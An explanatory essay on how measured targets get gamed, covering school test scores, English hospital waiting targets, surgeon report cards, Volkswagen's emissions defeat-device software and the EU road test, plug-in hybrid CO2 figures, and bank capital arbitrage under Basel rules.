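Suppose scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on the official test but by only 0.1 on a test that doesn't count. About four-fifths of the official gain may be inflation, but the remaining fifth is probably real. This estimate is rough, because the two tests never cover exactly the same topics and pupils may not try hard on the one that doesn't count. Even so, finding inflation does not settle whether the target helped, because pupils in this example probably learned something they might not have learned without the target.

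Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement*, used the National Assessment of Educational Progress to check whether the federal law produced real gains. Schools had little reason to coach for this federal test because it samples pupils and does not rate individual schools. Dee and Jacob compared states where school ratings were new with states that already rated their schools, where the law changed less.

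By 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' math scores by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. It also led to some gains in eighth-grade math, especially among low-achieving groups, but none in fourth-grade reading. The comparison assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends. If so, the law produced real learning in math, even though some schools were gaming their state tests.

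### College and earnings in Texas

Even a test that nobody games leaves out much of what schools are for. Deming and colleagues therefore followed Texas pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999 until they were about 25, and looked at their earnings, which a school could not manipulate to improve an old rating.

Texas rated each high school by the pass rate of its lowest-scoring group in that group's worst subject. To avoid the lowest rating, a school needed a rate of 25% in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50% in 2000. A school could be safe one year and at risk the next, so the researchers could compare pupils who attended the same school under different amounts of pressure. Other schools were close to earning "Recognized", the second-highest rating.

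The table gives the estimated effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

| Outcome | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to the second-highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 percentage points | +2.4 percentage points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
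| Annual earnings at about age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

The same test and rating system helped weak pupils in schools at risk of the lowest rating and harmed them in schools close to a higher one. Deming and colleagues think each school took the easiest route to a better rating. Pupils in special education did not count toward the pass rate, so a school could raise it by moving weak pupils there. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, 56% of whom had passed eighth-grade math, while schools near the higher rating had 114, of whom 84% had passed.

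If each school exempted five pupils who would have failed, the pass rate would rise from 56% to about 57% in the larger school and from 84% to almost 88% in the smaller one. The larger school would have to exempt many pupils to raise its pass rate much, so it had a stronger reason to teach them. Its pupils did take more math, including courses well beyond the level of the exam. In the smaller schools, weak pupils became more than twice as likely to enter special education. They no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they took less math. Once the researchers controlled for special education, the long-term harm disappeared.

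These estimates compare more pressure with less, so they cannot show whether Texas pupils would have done better with no ratings. Mansfield and Slichter (2026), in *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, studied the wider spread of such programs in the 1990s and early 2000s. They found that a typical program with high-stakes tests in seven grades added 0.1 years of schooling per pupil. Incomes also rose, but in most versions of the analysis the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they examined the skills that former pupils used in their jobs, they found no support for worries about teaching to the test.

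There is more evidence that pressure on the worst-rated schools can help. In *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, Eren, Figlio and colleagues found that when a school near the bottom of the scale in a Southern state received a lower rating, its pupils committed fewer crimes as adults. The pressure also made pupils less likely to rely on welfare programs until at least their early thirties.

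### Waiting times in England

English hospitals faced a harsher system. In 2001 the government began publishing a yearly star rating for each part of the National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. Managers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

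In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost none of the patients waiting for planned admission in England had been waiting more than 12 months. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had similar health services but no star ratings.

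England might have improved faster for reasons other than the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland to cancel out anything that affected both equally. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but with either source the targets reduced the share of patients facing long waits.

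Bevan and Hood also found plenty of gaming, some of it dangerous. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of services, someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. A graph of the times showed a spike at eight minutes and few calls just after it, where accurate times would have tapered off gradually. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, with some counting fewer than 10% of their calls and others more than 50%.

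Hospitals had a target for how long patients waited for a bed after an emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Official statistics for emergency departments also differed from patients' accounts. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. It is hard to explain a gap of 19 points by faulty memory alone. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the government claimed.

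Nobody systematically audited the figures behind the ratings, and Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real. They suspected that officials at the center preferred not to look for gaming, because finding it would spoil their success. They also expected gaming to spread, since honest managers would see that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

### Four hours in the emergency department

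The four-hour target lasted longer than the star ratings and produced some of the best evidence on whether a gamed target can still help people. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week owed about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, more than twice what it typically earned for treating a patient. Computer screens alerted staff as the limit approached. A medical student complained that managers appeared when a patient's stay neared three and a half hours, and that they did not care where a man with a heart attack went as long as he left the department.

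Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in departures at four hours. Economists call this bunching, and the Ludlow houses with exactly nine windows are an older example. Gruber and colleagues estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target and compared that with the actual distribution. They concluded that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left an average of 59 minutes sooner.

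Hospitals achieved some of this speed by gaming the target. Doctors admitted more patients to the hospital, and the extra patients received little further treatment there. Gruber and colleagues think many of these admissions were placeholders to meet the time limit. The government paid for them anyway, and its payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. But patients affected by the target were 14% less likely to die within 30 days.

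Comparing deaths among patients who left before and after four hours would be misleading, because the target changed who was in each group. Suppose that without the target, 100 patients would have left just before four hours and 4% of them would have died, while 200 would have left later and 7% would have died, for a total of 18 deaths. If the target moves all 300 to just before four hours and 15 die, it has apparently prevented three deaths.

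This reasoning holds only if the patients who left sooner were typical of those who would otherwise have waited. If doctors mainly hurried healthier patients, the expected number of deaths would be too high and the target would look better than it was. Gruber and colleagues checked the characteristics they could observe and found little meaningful difference. They could not compare hospitals before and after the target, because nobody had systematically recorded emergency waits before it began.

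The evidence points to faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, as the reason fewer patients died. How much sooner patients left varied with how sick they were but not with how crowded the wards were, and the reduction in deaths followed the same pattern. The increase in admissions varied with crowding but not with severity. Most of the reduction in deaths was also among patients with conditions that benefit from quick care. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers caution that comparisons between these groups do not prove causation.

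Other English data fit the same explanation. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million patients between 2016 and 2018. One extra death occurred within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving. Patients who wait that long may be sicker in ways the data do not record, so this is weaker evidence about cause than the spike at four hours.

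If Gruber and colleagues are right, the target saved lives even though staff partly gamed it. Staff could have produced the spike by falsifying departure times, but that would not have prevented any deaths.

### Surgeons who turn patients away

A patient's survival is much closer to the goal of medicine than the time spent in an emergency department, but surgeons can still game a target based on it. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. If a surgeon does 100 operations a year and normally loses two patients, one extra death raises his death rate by half. He can avoid much of that risk by declining to operate on the sickest patients, who may also have the most to gain from surgery.

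*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) examined these report cards using records of elderly heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, so surgeons could not improve the study's results by turning people away. Patients went to more suitable hospitals, but surgeons also shifted toward operating on healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, and better adjustment for risk might have reduced the harm.

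### When a gamed target still helps

Whether a target does more good than harm seems to depend more on the easiest way to improve the number than on how closely the number generally matches the goal. Surgeons could quickly lower their death rates by refusing to operate, which left the patient worse off. Emergency departments also had easy tricks, but they could not use them for every patient, and treating people faster was itself useful. In Texas, the easiest method depended on the size of the school. The size of the penalty does not explain these differences, because a heavier penalty would have encouraged both useful and harmful responses.

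This suggests that a regulator should look for the easiest way to meet a target before setting it, and close the most harmful shortcuts. Texas could have counted special education pupils, and the eye hospital's target could have covered follow-up appointments. These changes work only until someone finds another shortcut, so the regulator also needs a measure that is not part of the target.

That second measure has to come from someone else, and it should have little effect on the school's or hospital's rating. If Congress had closed schools over their results on the federal test, teachers would have started preparing pupils for it. A retest of a few randomly chosen classes is harder to game because it repeats the same measurement under supervision. Chicago disciplined several teachers and principals after its retest in 2002. But a retest finds only false scores. It would not have revealed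 that teachers were neglecting the weakest pupils, because the other pupils' scores were genuine.

The successes may also be unrepresentative. Researchers could find real gains in math and survival because separate tests and death records already existed. Where no such data exist, gaming is harder to detect and people have less reason to avoid it, so targets may work worse there than the published studies suggest.

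## Whether a test can be kept from being recognized: car emissions

Carmakers know exactly what their emissions test will contain, whereas Texas teachers could only guess from old papers what the next math exam would contain. Before a new model goes on sale in the United States or Europe, a laboratory runs it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds, called a "cycle", while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph. The rules also set the temperature of the laboratory and the condition of the car.

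Regulators publish the cycle so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every carmaker faces the same one. But publishing it also lets engineers cut emissions only at the speeds and loads in the test, which the industry calls cycle beating. Modern cars make this easier. The engine control unit, a computer, adjusts the fuel injection and pollution controls using readings such as speed, temperature and air pressure. The same readings can show whether the car might be on a test.

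*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes an early case. From 1991 to 1995, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. When the driver of a Cadillac turned it on, the engine switched to a richer mixture of fuel and air, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Air conditioning was a crude way to recognize a test, since many people drive with it off. But it was always off in the laboratory, so it reliably kept emissions down during tests, and General Motors lost little if some cars ran cleanly on ordinary trips too.

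### What a carmaker gains from a dirtier diesel

A diesel engine injects fuel into hot, compressed air. The two mix unevenly, so the engine produces soot as well as nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form harmful ozone. Engineers can reduce NOx in several ways, but each makes something else worse.

| Method | How it reduces NOx | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Feeds some exhaust back into the engine | More soot |
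| Storage catalyst | Traps NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then clears it with a few seconds of extra fuel | More fuel and more soot |
| Urea injection | Sprays a fluid into the exhaust that breaks NOx down | A more complex system, and a tank that someone has to refill |

A filter catches the soot, but the engine works harder as the filter fills up. About every 500 km the car must burn the soot off at high temperature, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filters would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, although the law required them to last 120,000.

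A company that relaxes its cars' NOx controls on the road can therefore sell cars that use less fuel and need fewer repairs. Buyers notice both benefits, but they can't easily detect the extra NOx, which mostly harms other people.

### The truck engines of the 1990s

In 1998, years before the Volkswagen scandal, the US government accused the leading makers of heavy diesel truck engines of programming the engines to pass the emissions test and then pollute on the highway. Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the EPA could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal from this case.

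The test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results, as Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines met the limit on the test, but the government said that once a truck had been on the open road for a while, its computer changed the fuel-injection timing to save fuel and make the engine more responsive, and NOx emissions rose. The EPA counted 1.3 million of these engines, emitting up to three times the permitted level. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of NOx and cite an estimate that this was like adding 65 million cars to the roads. The excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

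Seven companies agreed to spend over $1 billion to settle the charges, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, which the Justice Department called the largest in environmental enforcement history. The penalty was about $64 per engine, and the whole settlement about $800 per engine. If the software cut fuel use by 2% on a truck that burned $20,000 of fuel a year, the saving would have covered the penalty in two months. The trucking firms kept that saving, but the companies could sell engines more easily if they used less fuel.

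The engine makers continued to deny the accusations. They said the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. Because they settled, no court decided whether their software was an illegal defeat device. If the companies were right, the test looks even worse, because the EPA would have approved engines on results it knew did not describe highway driving.

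Regulators later began checking truck emissions on the road as well, but they kept approving cars mainly in the laboratory. Heavy penalties did not end the problem in trucks either. Cummins, one of the seven companies, has since agreed to pay $1.675 billion to settle new claims about defeat devices, according to the local news site Claycord.

### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Volkswagen's version was far more elaborate. Contag and colleagues reconstructed it by reading the code in the engine control units, with help from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, which supplied the units, called the key signal the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests it began as a way to control engine noise. The car ran cleanly enough to pass a test when the signal was on, and otherwise used the settings Volkswagen preferred for the road.

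When the engine started, the software checked whether the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50°C and 140°C and whether the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 meters. Almost any start below that altitude met these conditions, so almost every trip began in the clean mode.

The software then looked for evidence that the trip was not a test. Early versions counted engine revolutions and measured the time since the driver had first pressed the accelerator. From about May 2007, the software also compared time with distance. For each test profile, it stored two curves that gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by each moment.

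Suppose a car on one of these tests covers 6 km in the first ten minutes, and the curves allow anything from 5.5 to 6.5 km. A commuter in heavy traffic who has covered only 3 km by then is outside that range, so the software rules out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it has ruled out every test on its list, it switches to the dirtier settings.

The list grew from five profiles in 2007 to seven in early 2009 and later to ten. Some curves followed a known test closely, but others were much looser. One profile matched ten different test cycles, so a car on an ordinary trip could presumably stay inside it for some time. Four versions of the software apparently date from December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen. These versions had another check for the three newest profiles. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a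 second, the software ruled those tests out, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need steering.

The design follows the same reasoning as the Cadillac's. Volkswagen could have lost its approval to sell the car if the software mistook a test for ordinary driving, whereas the opposite mistake only used a little more fuel. It therefore made sense to treat every trip as a test until something ruled that out.

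To see how widespread the code was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for pairs of curves and compared them with published test cycles. They ran it on more than 920 versions of the software for Volkswagen's brands. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, about 44%, and at least one active profile in 333. In at least 247 versions, the signal changed the settings for recirculating exhaust. The researchers took their sample from tuning sites and Volkswagen's repair portal, so 44% is not an estimate of the share of cars affected.

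Contag and colleagues' program needed less than two minutes per version on average, at least a hundred times faster than a laboratory test. Regulators could use a similar program, but companies that expected it would hide the code differently. The Fiat 500X, which had a Bosch unit of the same family, cleaned its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time a standard test would normally be over. It did not compare its trip with any test. The program could not detect this method, and the researchers found it by hand. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test.

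### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

A non-profit research group, not a regulator, started the inquiry that ended Volkswagen's nearly seven-year deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The university had developed portable instruments for checking trucks after the 1998 settlement. The ICCT expected American diesels to be clean, because American limits were stricter, and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe.

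The engineers fitted the instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California, taking one of the Volkswagens as far as Seattle. The BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit for NOx. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The engineers got these results without knowing about the software. Their cars turned corners and got stuck in traffic, so the software detected that they were not being tested and switched to the dirtier settings.

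Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found that emissions were still too high, and joined the EPA in refusing to approve the next year's diesels until the company explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

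Coglianese and Nash cite a $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen in the United States. It covered just under half a million cars, or about $30,000 per car, compared with about $800 per truck engine in 1998. Much of the money went to buying cars back and compensating their owners. Worldwide, the affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. The penalty (Becker's f) turned out to be enormous, but it did not deter Volkswagen, whose managers presumably thought the probability of being caught (p) was close to zero. They were nearly right, since the discovery depended on a small group that had set out to prove something else.

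### Testing on ordinary roads

In 2017 the European Union began requiring new car models to pass a second test, on public roads. Officials had started work on it before the scandal, because measurements had shown that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. A tester attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes through a city, on country roads and on a motorway. Traffic, weather and hills differ from one trip to the next.

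The road test is much harder to game, even though its rules are public. Volkswagen's software could recognize laboratory cycles because very few real trips resemble them, so a few minutes of ordinary driving were usually enough to rule out a test. An ordinary drive could easily be part of a road test, so a car that keeps its emissions low whenever it might be tested has to do so almost all the time. Carmakers can still relax emissions controls where the test does not apply, such as in extreme cold or at very high altitude. They could also try to make the car detect the test instruments, but it would fail the test if it missed them even once.

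Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so the EU allows a margin in road tests. The laboratory limit for NOx from a new diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometer. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. The EU later lowered the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, and then to 1.1, or 88. Environmental groups saw the first margin as a gift to the industry, and carmakers had lobbied for a generous one. Even so, the first road limit was much stricter in practice than the old rule, under which a car could emit 80 milligrams per kilometer in the laboratory and 500 on the road.

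Roadside remote sensing provides an independent check on emissions. An instrument shines a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing car, and a camera reads the license plate so that researchers can look up the model and the rules it had to meet. No advance signal reaches the driver or the car's software. Measurements in several European cities found that diesel cars built in the years just before the road test was introduced emitted several times the 80-milligram limit on average. Cars that had to pass the road test emitted less than half as much, although the laboratory limit was the same.

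Each reading covers only about a second of driving, and newer cars have had less time to wear out, so the comparison probably overstates the road test's effect somewhat. Better pollution controls also became more common in these years, but carmakers could already buy most of that equipment before 2017. Some had installed it without using it fully, and the road test gave carmakers a reason to use it.

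### Carbon dioxide from the same carmakers

Each European carmaker must also meet a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of all the new cars it sells in a year. The figure for each model still comes from a laboratory test. A car emits CO2 in proportion to the fuel it burns, so buyers would prefer a car whose true figure is low, but they can see only the official figure when they choose.

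Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in the ICCT report *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, found that real emissions were 4% above the official value for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% above it for those registered in 2016. The EU used the same laboratory cycle throughout. If the gap had arisen only because the cycle didn't match how people drive, it should have stayed roughly constant, so growth on this scale suggests that carmakers were getting better at preparing cars for the test. They could do this without secret software. Contag and colleagues mention, for example, over-inflating the tires so that they roll more easily. Some of the growth may also have come from equipment that was switched off during the test, such as air conditioning.

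A more realistic laboratory test replaced the old cycle starting in 2017. In fuel logs that drivers kept on a German website, the gap between official and actual fuel use shrank to about 8% at first but has grown slowly since. New cars must also carry a meter that records fuel use and distance driven. The European Environment Agency says the European Commission, the EU's executive, must monitor this data to ensure that the official values remain representative.

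Díaz and colleagues analyzed the agency's data on nearly 8 million cars. They report how far real CO2 emissions exceeded the official ones, so a gap of 100% means a car emitted twice its official value.

| Year of registration | Cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The data cover about 40% of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, and the later sample may include too many expensive models. Díaz and colleagues also found somewhat larger gaps for plug-in hybrids than the Commission's researchers did. These problems could change the figures slightly, but they could not explain why plug-in hybrids emit about five times their official value.

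The gap between official and real emissions has weakened the EU's climate policy. From 2018 to 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. Fully electric cars accounted for nearly all of the real reduction. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

### Guessing how often people plug in

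A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the grid, and an engine for when the battery runs down. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, but it cannot measure how much each owner will use them. Officials therefore assume that a certain share of the distance will be electric, and call this share the utility factor. The official value is

official CO2 = u × B + (1 − u) × E

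where u is the utility factor, B is the car's emissions while it runs down its battery, and E is its emissions afterwards.

Suppose a car emits nothing in electric mode and 150 grams of CO2 per kilometer with the engine running. If officials assume that 80% of its driving is electric, its official value is 30 grams. If its owners drive electrically only 20% of the time, it averages 120 grams on the road.

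The formula assumes that people drive on electricity more often when the car has a longer electric range. Suppose the carmaker fits a larger battery, but owners charge so rarely that they still drive on electricity 20% of the time.

| Version | Assumed electric share | Official value (g/km) | Real value (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller battery | 80% | 30 | 120 | 300% |
| Larger battery | 84% | 24 | 120 | 400% |
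| Larger battery, lower utility factor | 50% | 75 | 120 | 60% |

The larger battery widens the gap from 300% to 400%, even though real emissions stay the same. The percentage changes this much because its denominator, the official number, is very small.

Something similar seems to have happened with plug-in hybrids in Europe. According to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, their average official emissions fell from 28 grams for cars registered in 2023 to 24 grams for those registered in 2024, while real emissions rose from 138 to 145 grams. The gap grew from 386% to 500% in percentage terms, but only by about a tenth in grams, from 110 to 121. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but it took these figures from the European Environment Agency's meter data, which covered 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024.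 On the road, those cars emitted only 14% less than conventional ones.

This gap exists mainly because owners charge their cars much less than officials assumed, and it would have been nearly as large if every carmaker had been honest. By contrast, cheating caused most of the difference between Volkswagen diesels' NOx emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

Even so, a carmaker can exploit a mistake it did not make by designing hybrids to earn a low official value and selling them to people who are unlikely to plug them in, such as employees whose employer pays for their gasoline but not for electricity at home. The meter data do not show how often carmakers do this deliberately. But the data have been public since 2024, so everyone involved knows that the utility factor is much too high.

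### The dispute over correcting the utility factor

A correction would be expensive for carmakers. In *Good on Paper*, an analysis on a personal website, LeRaffl (2026) writes that a company pays €95 for every gram by which its average exceeds its target, multiplied by the number of cars it registers that year. If a company sold a million cars a year and exactly met its target, and a tenth of those cars were hybrids like the one with the larger battery, raising their official value from 24 to 75 grams would raise the company's average by 5.1 grams. It would be fined about €485 million a year unless it sold more electric cars or improved the others.

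The EU made a first correction in 2025, too late to affect the cars in the data above. It planned another for November 29, 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed to postpone it until January 1, 2030, for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission said this would give carmakers "temporary short-term flexibility" to invest in better hybrids, according to *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. The German car industry association welcomed the proposal, saying it would help suppliers. Transport & Environment had argued against any such delay.

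The freeze would apply retroactively, but it is not yet final. LeRaffl expects a committee vote on December 8, and member states or the European Parliament may still object. Potter points out in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that carmakers will meanwhile plan their next models around the 2025 figures.

The Commission's case depends on whether people whose hybrids have a longer electric range do more of their driving on electricity. They could, since a larger battery covers more of a daily commute, but the averages for 2023 and 2024 are not encouraging. The proposal also creates a new threshold. If carmakers respond to it as householders in Ludlow did to the window tax, few will sell a hybrid with a range just below it, such as 78 km.

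The Commission intends to update the utility factor regularly from 2030, using real-world driving data. Díaz and colleagues also want a mechanism that would lower a company's future CO2 target to offset any growth in its gap. A company would then gain less from an official value that was too low, whether because of clever preparation for the test or a bad assumption about drivers. EU law already required the Commission to assess such a mechanism by 2026, for possible use from 2030.

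### Why the two limits fared differently

Cars now meet the NOx limit, at least roughly, because they have to pass a test on the road before being sold. Regulators have better data on CO2, which is measured by meters in millions of cars rather than by portable instruments on a few. But the CO2 targets still use only the official values, so a carmaker whose hybrids emit six times their official value pays nothing for the difference.

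A road test would not have solved the problem with plug-in hybrids. The tester would first have to decide whether to charge the battery, and officials had guessed wrong about whether owners would. A car's NOx emissions depend largely on the equipment and software its maker chooses, so a few cars driven by strangers can show whether a model is clean. A plug-in hybrid's CO2 emissions depend much more on the owner's habits, which only data from many owners can reveal.

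Carmakers do not control whether drivers plug in, but they have some influence through the range and charging speed they offer and the customers they sell to. They also already receive credit for electric driving that never happens. Using the measured average for each model would remove that credit without requiring anyone to prove bad intent.

The politics differed too. After 2015 it was hard to argue in public that diesels should be allowed to emit several times the limit. Correcting the utility factor is a technical change, with no wrongdoer to blame. It would also raise the official emissions of almost every carmaker that sells plug-in hybrids, just as European companies are struggling against cheaper Chinese cars. Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, notes that plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to carmakers' compliance with the CO2 targets.

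If the meters determined fines, carmakers would have a reason to interfere with them. Regulators check the meters' accuracy when they approve a model, but all the data published so far came through the manufacturers. Since 2023 member states have also collected readings at routine vehicle inspections, and publishing these would give outsiders a second set to compare with the manufacturers' data.

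## Whether revising a rule closes the gap or moves it: bank capital

Since 1988, regulators have rewritten the international standards on bank capital twice, with many smaller repairs in between, and banks have adapted each time. The standards are therefore a good case for examining whether revision closes the gap between a rule and its purpose or only moves it.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, not from depositors or lenders. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies, using $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If the companies fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If the loss is $10 million, the bank cannot repay all its depositors, and the government may have to step in.

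Shareholders often prefer to put in less capital. If the loans earn $1 million a year after costs, they return 12.5% on $8 million of capital but 125% on $0.8 million. Other people bear some of the extra risk, because governments insure deposits and one bank's failure can damage other banks.

### One loan book under Basel I

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum, Basel I, in 1988. Its basic formula was

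required capital = 8% × the sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

The risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts toward a bank's capital requirement. It was 100% for loans to companies, 50% for most home mortgages and zero for the government bonds of rich countries. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of corporate loans, $4 million for the same amount of mortgages and nothing for the bonds.

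Every company had the same weight, however likely it was to default. A bank could replace safe borrowers with risky ones, charge more interest and still need only $8 million of capital.

The average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at large banks in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Basel Committee and asked whether banks had offset some of this increase by choosing riskier assets with the same risk weight, or by capital arbitrage. Capital arbitrage is a form of regulatory arbitrage in which a bank restructures its business to need less capital while keeping much the same risk.

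David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described the main techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). In one, a bank promised to cover the first losses on a pool of loans that investors had financed. A promise to cover the first $5 million required $5 million of capital if the bank had made the loans itself and then sold them, but only 8% of that, or $0.4 million, if a separate company set up for the purpose had made them. American regulators removed this difference in 2001.

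Jones thought that blocking arbitrage without correcting the risk weights could do more harm than good. Basel I required too much capital for very safe loans, and arbitrage let banks keep making those loans.

### A guarantee of less than a year

Banks found a larger gap in the rules for guarantees. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to buy loans and other assets. Conduits typically held assets lasting three to five years and paid for them by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that they had to renew every 30 days or less. The bank promised to buy the paper back if investors stopped renewing it.

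Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks designed this promise. Regulators required full capital for a "credit guarantee", which covered losses on the assets, but none for a short-term "liquidity guarantee", which was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash and lapsed if the assets defaulted. Banks defined default by slow-moving signs, such as a downgrade to junk status, so investors almost always had time to get their money back before the guarantee lapsed. The liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly all the credit risk without counting as a credit guarantee.

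American regulators changed this treatment in 2004. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) acknowledges that the bank bears credit risk however short the guarantee is. The regulators first proposed counting 20% of the guaranteed amount. In seven of the 13 letters they received, commenters called this too high, and the regulators settled on 10%.

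| Where the bank keeps its $100 million of corporate loans | Share that counts | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | 100% | $8 million |
| In a conduit, with a guarantee of a year or less, before September 30, 2004 | 0% | $0 |
| In the same conduit after that date | 10% | $0.8 million |
| In a conduit with a guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $4 million |

The true figure before 2004 was usually a little above zero, because most banks also gave a credit guarantee on 5–10% of the conduit's assets.

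The 2004 rule closed a tenth of the gap and made the rest permanent. After the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, the American accounting board told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets, which would have brought the requirement back to $8 million. Bank regulators instead let banks leave those assets out when calculating risk-weighted capital.

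The regulators did refuse to exempt conduits from a second American rule, which compared capital with total assets and ignored risk weights. Banks got around that rule too, by selling outside investors a note that absorbed the conduit's expected losses, which were tiny on past data. The accounting rules then let the banks take the whole conduit off the balance sheet. According to an industry estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite, these notes amounted to about 0.1% of conduit assets, or $100,000 for the loan book in the example.

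Conduits had stopped growing in 2001, when stricter treatment seemed likely. After that threat passed, the paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of paper, slightly more than the bank's core capital. Conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had issued paper worth more than twice its core capital.

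### Who bore the losses

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Investors began refusing to renew conduits' paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

The losses fell mostly on the banks, which shows that they had not really passed the risk on to investors. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 defaulted by the end of 2008, and that every investor with a liquidity guarantee was paid in full. The banks had to take back the assets. If these lost 5–15% of their value, the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, against which they had held almost no capital.

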